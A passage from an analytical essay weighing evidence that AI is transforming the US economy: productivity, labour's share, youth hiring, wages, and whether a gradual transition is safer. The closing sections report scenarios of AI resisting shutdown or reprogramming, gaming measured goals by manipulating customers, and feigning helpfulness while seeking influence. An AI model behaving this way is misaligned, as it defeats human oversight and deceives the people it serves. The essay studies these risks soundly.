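2. They simulate many possible paths after 2019 with the same kind of fluctuations. These paths don't continue the trend. They fluctuate around its level in 2010.
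3. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated paths. A value above 95% of them counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
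| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's supply-chain share for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; total energy use |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators received a mild or strong grade, whereas we would expect two or three to do so by chance if all 12 were still fluctuating around their 2010 levels. The choice of 2010 explains much of the difference, because an indicator that was already rising before 2020 can receive a strong grade just by continuing to rise at the old pace. Both of the strong indicators fit this description, and the researchers note that each "continues its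 historical upward trend". They chose the method deliberately, because they count a persistent trend as evidence. This makes sense for judging how far the economy has moved towards relying on capital, but a strong grade doesn't show that AI caused the movement or sped it up.

The indicators that have moved mostly describe what the economy invests in, while those that measure growth are all neutral. Both supply-chain measures are also neutral, with the one for electronics flat or slightly falling. The supply-chain measures are probably the tracker's best evidence that explosive growth is not close, since a loop in which machines build machines should affect them early.

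The readings in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) changed little between May and July. In May, the summary listed seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. By July, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, though the note still described them as elevated but not decisively unusual. Expectations of an AI boom could push real interest rates up, but so could the Federal Reserve. In November, Lucia Mutikani reported in Reuters' *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that economists expected the Fed to raise rates in December because of inflation linked to the war with Iran. In an earlier version of the tracker, the economist Phil Trammell wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the macroeconomic data.

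### Productivity since 2019

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 2.8% economists had expected, according to the newest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, published on 5 November (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed.

An annualized rate shows how much productivity would grow in a year if one quarter's pace continued, which it rarely does. According to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, the rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 2.8% in the fourth. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, which the bureau raised to 2.1% three months later. Growth over a full year is steadier. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter,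 according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Since the last quarter of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now almost 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, according to newmoney's Greek report *ΗΠΑ*. Recent growth is therefore strong compared with the weak decade after the financial crisis, but only average for the past 80 years.

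AI is also a poor explanation for the timing of the faster growth, which began three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024, by 2.2% in 2025 on the first official estimate, and by 2.1% in the most recent year. Productivity growth slowed a little while AI improved enormously, but a few years of such volatile data can't establish a trend.

### Labour's falling share

The same release put labour's share of output at 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already announced a record low of 52.8% for the previous quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It must have since revised that figure upwards, because otherwise 53.0% would not be a record. The bureau also raised its estimate of second-quarter labour costs in the November release, which fits such a revision. Differences of a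 few tenths of a point between quarters therefore mean little.

A broader measure shows a similar pattern. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter. This year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The 49.6% figure is lower than the narrower measure because it covers the whole economy, including rent and the income that homeowners in effect receive from their own homes.

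The economist Ray Perryman writes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that labour's share stayed between 60% and 66% for most of the period after the Second World War. It fell substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, and has fallen steeply again since the beginning of 2025. AI cannot have caused the earlier falls. It could have contributed to the latest one, but so could profits that rose for other reasons, and the totals don't separate these causes.

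Perryman also explains why owners of capital have gained less than workers have lost. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income pays for replacing worn-out equipment, and about ten cents goes to taxes such as sales and property tax. After subtracting both, he puts the share of net income that goes to profits, interest and rents at 22.6%, up from about 17% in 2000. The adjustment for replacing equipment is becoming more important because computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. A company that spends $100 million on chips and replaces them after five years needs $20 million a year to replace them. That $20 million counts towards capital's gross share even if the chips earn their owner no profit.

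### The J-curve and the dispute over AI's part

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, gave the most optimistic reading of the productivity data. He cited productivity growth of 2.7% in 2025 and interpreted this as the upswing of a "productivity J-curve". The idea is that a general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it.

Adopting AI can make measured productivity fall at first and then rise by more than the real improvement. Suppose the staff of an insurance office settle 100 claims in every 100 hours of work. The office buys AI software, and for a year the staff spend 10 of every 100 hours redesigning procedures and learning to use it. They now settle 90 claims, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The staff are no less productive, because the redesign is an investment that the statistics don't count as output. Once it is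 finished, they spend all their hours on claims again and settle 120. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but part of that rise is recovery from the dip, and the real improvement over the original 100 claims is 20%.

The mechanism is plausible and resembles what happened when factories adopted electric motors. It would explain why AI's effects might arrive late and why early gains could look larger than they are. But as an account of the recent data it is too easy to defend, because it fits slow growth, when firms are still investing, as well as fast growth, when the investment is paying off. To test it, economists need to follow firms that adopt AI heavily and check whether their productivity first falls and then rises relative to similar firms.

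Later data have also weakened the case for Brynjolfsson's 2.7% figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published the month after his claim, reports that average productivity in 2025 was only 2.2% higher than in 2024, a smaller rise than the year before. Productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was closer to his figure, at 2.8% above a year earlier. His own lab's tracker classed productivity growth as neutral in July, although a small upswing could still be under way, because the tracker needs an unusually high reading before it reports even mild evidence of one.

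Other researchers are more doubtful. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, question whether there is a productivity boom at all. Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity has picked up, but attribute this mostly to causes older than generative AI, and find that AI's own effect still appears small. They think this is mainly because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the technology is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

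The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis sees early signs of an AI effect in the information sector, which includes software and online services. We would expect gains there first, because AI is unusually good at programming. But the sector also includes companies that sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Rapid growth in their sales shows that customers want AI, but not that it has made them more productive. The same gains in insurance or accounting would be much better evidence that AI makes its users more productive.

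Carollo and colleagues have the better argument on timing. The improvement began in 2019, so a cause that arrived in late 2022 can't have started it, though it may have helped sustain it. The other causes are less clear, and until economists can measure them, it will be hard to say how much of the current 2.2% comes from AI.

### Building data centres and using AI

Building data centres for AI can raise output long before anyone uses them, because a data centre counts as investment while it is being built. The effect on growth depends on how fast this spending rises. If a country raises its spending on data centres from 1% of output to 2%, that adds about one percentage point to growth that year, less whatever it spends on imported chips. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing further to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it lowers growth by about a point.

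When a claims handler uses AI to settle more claims in a day, the gain lasts for as long as she uses the software, even if no one builds another data centre. The weak claim depends on gains of this kind, because an investment boom could come from expectations that later turn out to be wrong.

Labour productivity mixes the two effects, since it rises whenever workers have more equipment:

*Growth of labour productivity = growth of total factor productivity + capital share × growth of capital per hour worked*

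With a capital share of 40%, labour productivity growth rises by 0.7 points if capital per hour grows 1.75 points faster. That would account for the whole improvement since 2019, even if equipment were used no more efficiently. Stanford's tracker shows no break in total factor productivity, which excludes this effect.

The tracker's grades largely fit an economy that is building data centres quickly but using AI only moderately. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment has returned to the levels of the early 2000s, reversing a decline between 2000 and 2015 that Nordhaus had noticed. Electricity generation has picked up slightly. Output and productivity growth have stayed within their past ranges. Surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show that use of AI at work has generally increased, but some recent surveys found a fall.

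Building data centres can even make the rest of the economy look worse for a while. Demand from data centres has driven up the price of memory chips, so a firm that makes cars or phones pays more for them whether or not it benefits from AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

### What these data could reveal

Growth data can detect an explosion easily and a small change hardly at all. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points around its average. The uncertainty in an average over *n* years is then about 1.5/√*n* points, and a change in the underlying rate stands out once it is twice as large as this. The number of years needed is therefore

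*n* = (2 × 1.5 / change in growth)²

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years of data needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.07 points, Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect | About 1,800 |
| 0.7 points, the difference between 2007–2019 and the years since | 18 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 3 points | 1 |
| 17 points, enough to take growth from about 3% to 20% | Less than 1 |

The calculation is generous because it assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly and that each year is independent. Even so, the improvement since 2019 has lasted less than seven years, too short to rule out chance. If AI adds one point a year from now on, the gain should be clear in the statistics by about 2035, though it will never show up there if Acemoglu is right.

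Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book dated the singularity to 2045, and an explosion in growth by then would have to become visible much earlier. He was writing about machine intelligence, so 20% annual growth isn't strictly part of his forecast, but it is hard to imagine the world he describes without it. American business output has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019. To pass 20% by 2045, that rate would have to double three times, or roughly every six years, reaching 5.4% in the early 2030s and about 11% by the end of that decade. No doubling has begun so far. If growth is still below 3% in 2035, it will have to accelerate extremely abruptly to meet Kurzweil's date.

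The weak claim is harder to test this way because it allows for a wide range of growth rates. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century while growth stayed roughly steady, and that could happen again. Flat productivity growth doesn't contradict the claim that AI is taking over more intelligent work. It would contradict the forecast of profound effects only if it lasted for decades, or if the forecast included a specific figure, such as an extra percentage point of growth sustained for ten years.

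Capital's share of income can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI. A rise would be stronger evidence that AI is taking over tasks if it were fastest in the industries that use AI most, and if total factor productivity rose there too. Comparing industries can also give an answer sooner than national averages, because a recession or a war affects all industries at once and so largely drops out of the comparison.

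Nordhaus wrote that a singularity "will flash warning signals" long before it arrives. In his model, capital's share of income climbs for decades before growth rises sharply. A software feedback loop might give much less warning. If AI took over AI research and its capabilities multiplied within months, as Forethought considers possible, the national accounts would show almost no effect until firms put the new systems to work. The first sign would be faster progress inside AI companies, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't measure.

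## What has happened to jobs and wages

By mid-2026 AI had not put large numbers of Americans out of work, but employers were hiring far fewer people in their early twenties for the work AI does best. Researchers disagree about how much of this drop AI has caused. Job records can be more informative than growth figures because researchers can use them to compare people in the same economy who differ in age, occupation and whether their employer uses AI.

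### The race between automation and new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people keep roughly the same share of the work as long as new tasks appear as fast as firms automate old ones. An imbalance can partly correct itself, because when automation makes labour cheaper, firms have less reason to automate further and more reason to invent products that need human workers.

The effect on pay follows from simple accounting:

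*Average pay = labour's share of output × output per worker*

Suppose automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%. Output per worker must then rise by 11% to keep pay where it was. If output rises by 5%, pay falls by 5.5%, and if it rises by 20%, pay rises by 8%. Workers therefore fare worst when machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace, because such machines add little to output. New tasks help by raising labour's share again. If they bring it back to 60%, pay rises by the same 5% as output. Over a longer period, cheaper production also attracts more capital, which is why Simon expected workers to gain overall.

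AI's effect on employment in an occupation depends largely on how much more of its product people want. If software doubles what each worker can do and customers want 50% more, employment falls by a quarter. If customers want three times as much, employment rises by half. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that occupied a staff of about 35. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the same council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased the demand for economists. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, even though AI can outperform doctors at some of their work.

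The effect on jobs and wages also depends on which tasks the software takes over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, draw on an argument about expertise by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software fills in a claims handler's forms and she still handles the difficult disputes, fewer people can do the remaining work, so there may be fewer jobs at higher pay. If the software decides the claims and she only reads out the answer, almost anyone can do the job and pay tends to fall.

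### What happened to the horses

Chace (2025) thinks people will lose the race, and compares them to horses. In 1915, 22 million horses worked in the United States, and the country now has about two million, working or not. He argues that people still had work after earlier machines replaced muscle because they could also think, but that machines are now replacing thought too.

Economists often answer such fears by pointing to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When machines make production cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. Chace accepts this but sees no reason why people must do the new work. After 1915, for example, there was plenty of new haulage work, but lorries did it rather than horses.

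This is the best part of his argument, and it applies directly to Acemoglu and Restrepo's race, in which people need an initial advantage in new tasks. The example of horses is weaker evidence, because horses were useful for very little besides their strength and couldn't retrain. Simon had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same example.

Chace expects unemployment to rise suddenly rather than gradually. As long as people can do some jobs that machines can't, he thinks nearly everyone will find work, though they will have to change jobs faster and faster. Once machines can do the last of those jobs, he expects an "avalanche" from full employment to almost none, perhaps around 2040. Today's high employment is therefore not evidence against his prediction. But the prediction requires the last human jobs to disappear at almost the same time, and it is hard to see why hospice nurses and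 people who rewire old houses would lose their work in the same year.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine

Economists have another answer, which works even if machines are better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 60 letters or take 20 phone calls, while a claims handler can write two letters or take four calls. In the time each takes to handle one call, the AI could write three letters and the claims handler half a letter. If she spends an hour taking four calls, the AI is free to write 12 more letters, six times as many as she could have written in that hour. She has a comparative advantage in calls, although the AI is five times faster at them.

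Susskind illustrates the point with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he would be foolish to give up football for knitting, so slower knitters would keep their jobs.

But there is only one Messi. If anyone could make copies of him for a few dollars, clubs would soon have all they wanted, and the rest would be free to do other work, such as knitting. Similarly, nobody will pay the claims handler more than the AI would cost for the same work. The AI needs 12 minutes for the four calls she handles in an hour, so if AI time costs $60 an hour, she can earn at most $12 an hour. If machines become so plentiful that AI time costs $1 an hour, she can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

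Letters would be cheaper too, so her 20 cents would still buy 12 of them. But she would struggle to afford rent, food and heating, which depend on land and energy and wouldn't fall in price nearly as fast. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something in 1930 as well, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. So comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. Susskind has built models in which wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. More optimistic models depend heavily on a steady supply of new tasks that suit people.

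### Work that people might keep

Susskind also gives two reasons, besides comparative advantage, why some paid work would remain even if machines could do every useful task more productively than people.

Customers sometimes care how a thing was made. Visitors admire the Sistine Chapel partly because a man painted it. After Deep Blue won in 1997, Kasparov hoped that teams of people and computers would keep human players useful. That hope failed, because people probably add nothing to a modern chess program, but chess became more popular than it had been for decades. Spectators want to watch people compete. People also sometimes want another person to feel what they are going through, for instance at the end of life, and a machine that correctly identifies the emotion would be no substitute.

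The other reason is moral. Many people believe a human should decide criminal sentences and whether to fire a weapon, however accurate the machine is. Some think only a person can exercise moral judgment, and others think only a person can be held responsible for the result.

Susskind acknowledges that these reasons are fragile. Few patients would insist on a human diagnosis if a machine's were far more reliable, and tastes may shift towards things that machines make. Moral objections last only if they don't depend on results. For example, the argument that judges should be human because they explain their decisions better will fail when a machine explains them better.

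There may also be too few jobs. Chess is hugely popular but supports very few professional players. Care and teaching could employ far more people, but only if customers can pay for them, and most customers get their money from jobs. Nobody can test any of this yet, because machines are nowhere near doing everything better than people, but researchers can test whether machines have begun to push people out of their current work.

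### Young workers in the payroll data

The most influential evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published their findings in August 2025 and extended them a year later to cover January 2021 to June 2026. They follow a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

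Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. That is a slowdown at most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

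This gap arose because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they fired people. After 2022, young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs.

The clearest sign that AI is involved comes from records of whether people hand Claude a whole task or work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but held steady or grew where they mostly work with the model. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on experience. That makes sense if language models have learned what is written down. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

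This result fits the weak claim best, because the losses are in many kinds of office work that rely on formal knowledge, and they persist after excluding computing jobs and technology firms. But it doesn't rule out ordinary automation, which can also hurt some workers long before the effect is visible in total employment, as power looms did to weavers.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

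The timing of ChatGPT's release makes its effect on jobs hard to isolate. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, in March 2022. When borrowing is expensive, firms postpone expansion and stop hiring, which hurts people who don't yet have a job more than those who do. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then needed few new workers. Either of these could have produced the pattern in the payroll data even if AI had no effect.

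The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of young graduates' trouble in the job market to a low rate of hiring across the economy. The information sector, which is especially exposed to AI, has been losing jobs but employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms they can follow back to 2018. Young people's employment did 17.9 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap only to 17.8 points. This adjustment is not conclusive because the sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau records and estimated that interest rates could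 account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment up to mid-2025, but not for the rapid fall in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI.

The pandemic boom explains much of the decline in exposed jobs for young people, though probably not all of it. These jobs gained about 13 points relative to other jobs up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the boom by late 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap was still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

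Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the finding most, reducing the estimate from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well lowers it to 8, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It is unclear whether the researchers should adjust for education. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjusted estimate is better. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

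The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 in the American Community Survey. The researchers' summary of their study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

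AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, because the other explanations don't predict that the losses would vary with how people use the models. But the 19% figure measures the whole gap, and AI's share of it could be far smaller.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, rank college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates used to take. The Census Bureau's version, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that for the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both findings can be right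 because a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop has lost income but isn't unemployed, and trouble in a few majors may barely show in an average over all of them.

### Danish firms with and without AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but an employer in an exposed industry may not use it at all. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead asked workers about their use of AI. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The late-2024 survey covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

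*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared how the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT's release. It found no difference and could rule out an effect larger than 1%. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, so workers had not received the whole saving as pay. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out effects above 2% on earnings and hours, even for people who use chatbots every day.

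The revision also contains the most serious challenge to the American payroll study. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. If AI were doing beginners' work, we would expect a faster fall at the firms that encouraged it.

Danish records through December 2024 do not fit a simple account in which firms adopt AI and stop hiring juniors. But AI might also reduce hiring at firms that have not adopted it, because they expect to use it soon or are losing customers to a competitor that already does. The records also end before AI could finish long tasks on its own, and even at the workplaces most supportive of chatbot use, only 28% of workers used a chatbot daily.

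In the Danish data, about 8% of chatbot users had also taken on new tasks because of the tools, and 17% had where the employer promoted the tools. These tasks included drafting material with AI, checking its output and fitting the tools into the firm's procedures. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their jobs. This is the pattern we would expect from ordinary automation, in which people move into new work as machines take over their old tasks.

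Some of these tasks may not last, though. People check AI's work because it makes mistakes, so better models will need less checking. If people are still gaining new tasks when the models rarely fail, that will be much stronger evidence that Acemoglu and Restrepo's race is continuing as before.

### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for larger disruptions by tracking how the mix of occupations changes from month to month, since mass automation would move workers out of jobs exposed to AI and into others. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs hardly changed, and people from those jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. EconoTimes reports that an October 2026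 update again found no connection between AI use and employment.

The Budget Lab researchers admit that their method could miss small effects, and the payroll findings are small enough to be missed easily. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in those jobs is about 0.6% of all employment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly call the overall effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think that most of the transition is still to come.

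These results count against the prediction that AI would already have caused mass unemployment. They cannot distinguish the weak claim from ordinary automation, because both allow for a stable labour market a few years into a slow change. The results also fit Chace's view that the labour market will stay stable almost until the end.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a bigger change. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). That estimate depends on assuming the trend would have continued. The more solid figure is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The payroll study may understate such a fall because it follows only firms that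 survived, which tend to grow faster than average. But the report's researchers also name interest rates and pandemic hiring as possible causes.

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence, because they mostly show which explanations companies find convenient. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts from January to August 2026, about 22% of the total and more than twice the number for all of 2025. But an employer that has hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm efficient, which is known as "AI washing". Companies may also leave AI out of their explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed large cuts to reducing bureaucracy, even though it was pushing into AI at the time.

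### Pay, and the missing first rung

So far AI seems to have affected who gets hired more than what they earn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and unexposed jobs. Their records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers rarely cut salaries quickly. AI may also be removing both expert and routine tasks, with opposite effects on pay.

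Advertised pay has risen faster in jobs exposed to AI. The recruitment site Indeed puts the difference since ChatGPT's release at 5.7%, after allowing for changes in the mix of occupations. Part of that difference comes from changes in which jobs firms advertise, rather than higher pay for the same job. If a firm advertises five junior jobs at $50,000 and five senior ones at $100,000, the average is $75,000. If it then advertises only two of the junior jobs, the average rises to nearly $86,000, even though the pay for each job is unchanged. When Indeed compared the same job titles and allowed for seniority, the difference shrank to 2.4%.

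The remaining evidence is consistent with AI making experienced people more valuable. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This doesn't prove that the chatbots helped, because people who seek out new tools may be more likely to find better jobs anyway.

Experience protects workers, but some people may never get the chance to acquire it. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior staff will come from if junior roles disappear. An insurer that stops hiring trainee claims handlers saves money at first, but perhaps ten years later it runs short of people who can handle a difficult dispute. It will have to start training beginners again unless AI can handle such disputes by then, in which case experienced handlers will be competing with AI too.

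## Whether a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it takes over work step by step and no machine intelligence runs away. The weak claim doesn't predict the best-known disaster scenarios, in which a superintelligence seizes control before anyone can react, but some other routes to catastrophe don't require a sudden leap in what machines can do.

The debate is mostly about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. For the second kind, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on machines isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

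### What extra time is worth

Slow change gives people a chance to learn from mistakes. Suppose insurers start using software to decide claims, it wrongly refuses some, and a regulator needs two years to notice and change the rules. If the software's share of claims grows by five percentage points a year, it will decide 10% of claims when the new rules arrive. If insurers instead hand over every claim within six months, all their customers are exposed to its errors for a year and a half. Gradual progress also makes it less likely that one AI system gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, including other AI systems.

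In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe the opposite situation. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) They argue that once a powerful AI with the wrong goals took control, it would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, so its developers would have to get its goals right on the first try.

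Earlier economic work considers how people might use the extra time. In that work, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. For example, if risk is proportional to consumption divided by safety spending, it halves when consumption doubles and safety spending quadruples. As people get richer and notice the danger, they spend more on safety, so the risk first rises and then falls.

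Without that spending, slow growth only postpones the catastrophe. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, nobody spends anything on safety and the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. The expected time to extinction is then

*T* = √(π/(2*εg*))

where *g* is the growth rate and *ε* is how strongly consumption raises the risk. With *ε* at 0.001, humanity lasts 72 years on average if the economy grows by 30% a year, and 229 years if it grows by 3%. Growing a tenth as fast therefore buys only about three times as long. The scenario is about an economy run by AI, but the arithmetic is the same if people run it. Slowness makes people safer only if they use the time to reduce the risk.

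### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people may lose the power to correct the system while the change is under way. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
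3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their profits to influence laws.
6. If all three drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

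Society as a whole can drift away from what people want even if each AI system does what its user asks.

Firms produce and sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people get that money from work. If wages shrink, people could still live well on shares or state benefits while most economic activity serves other ends. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

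A similar change could happen to governments. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%.

| Labour's share of national income | Tax revenue, as a share of national income | Part of revenue that comes from wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 26% | 69% |
| 30% | 23% | 39% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 7% |

The state's revenue falls by only about a fifth relative to national income, but it has much less financial reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and willing to work. Governments also now need people as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines did those jobs, a government could ignore protests that would once have brought it down.

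Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have little political power but many live comfortably. These two countries are better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it has continued to need its workers. The comparison suggests that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them, but not that it always will.

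The argument about culture is less convincing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that very harmful ideas have tended to die out along with the communities that adopted them, and that AI could keep such ideas going without human followers. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Its conversations spread online and entered the training data of later models, some of which can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people wrote the news stories about Sydney and shared its conversations, so it is a poor example of a culture that can survive without people.

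Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to rein in a failing one can just move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, they become dependent on the state at the same time as it stops depending on them.

### When the warnings stop

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a slow failure six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). His argument starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Suppose an insurer judges its claims software by the number of complaints. The software might reduce complaints by settling claims more fairly, or by getting better at persuading customers that they have no case, and the insurer couldn't tell which from its figures.

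People can correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. But as the systems get more complicated, AI takes over checking them too, and people again have to judge that AI by something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for a time, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

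Christiano's other scenario ends with "a bang". Training rewards systems that perform well, and an AI that wants influence has a good reason to perform well because doing so gains it more. Such systems would behave helpfully until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. The scenario depends heavily on how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, which Christiano admits he doesn't know.

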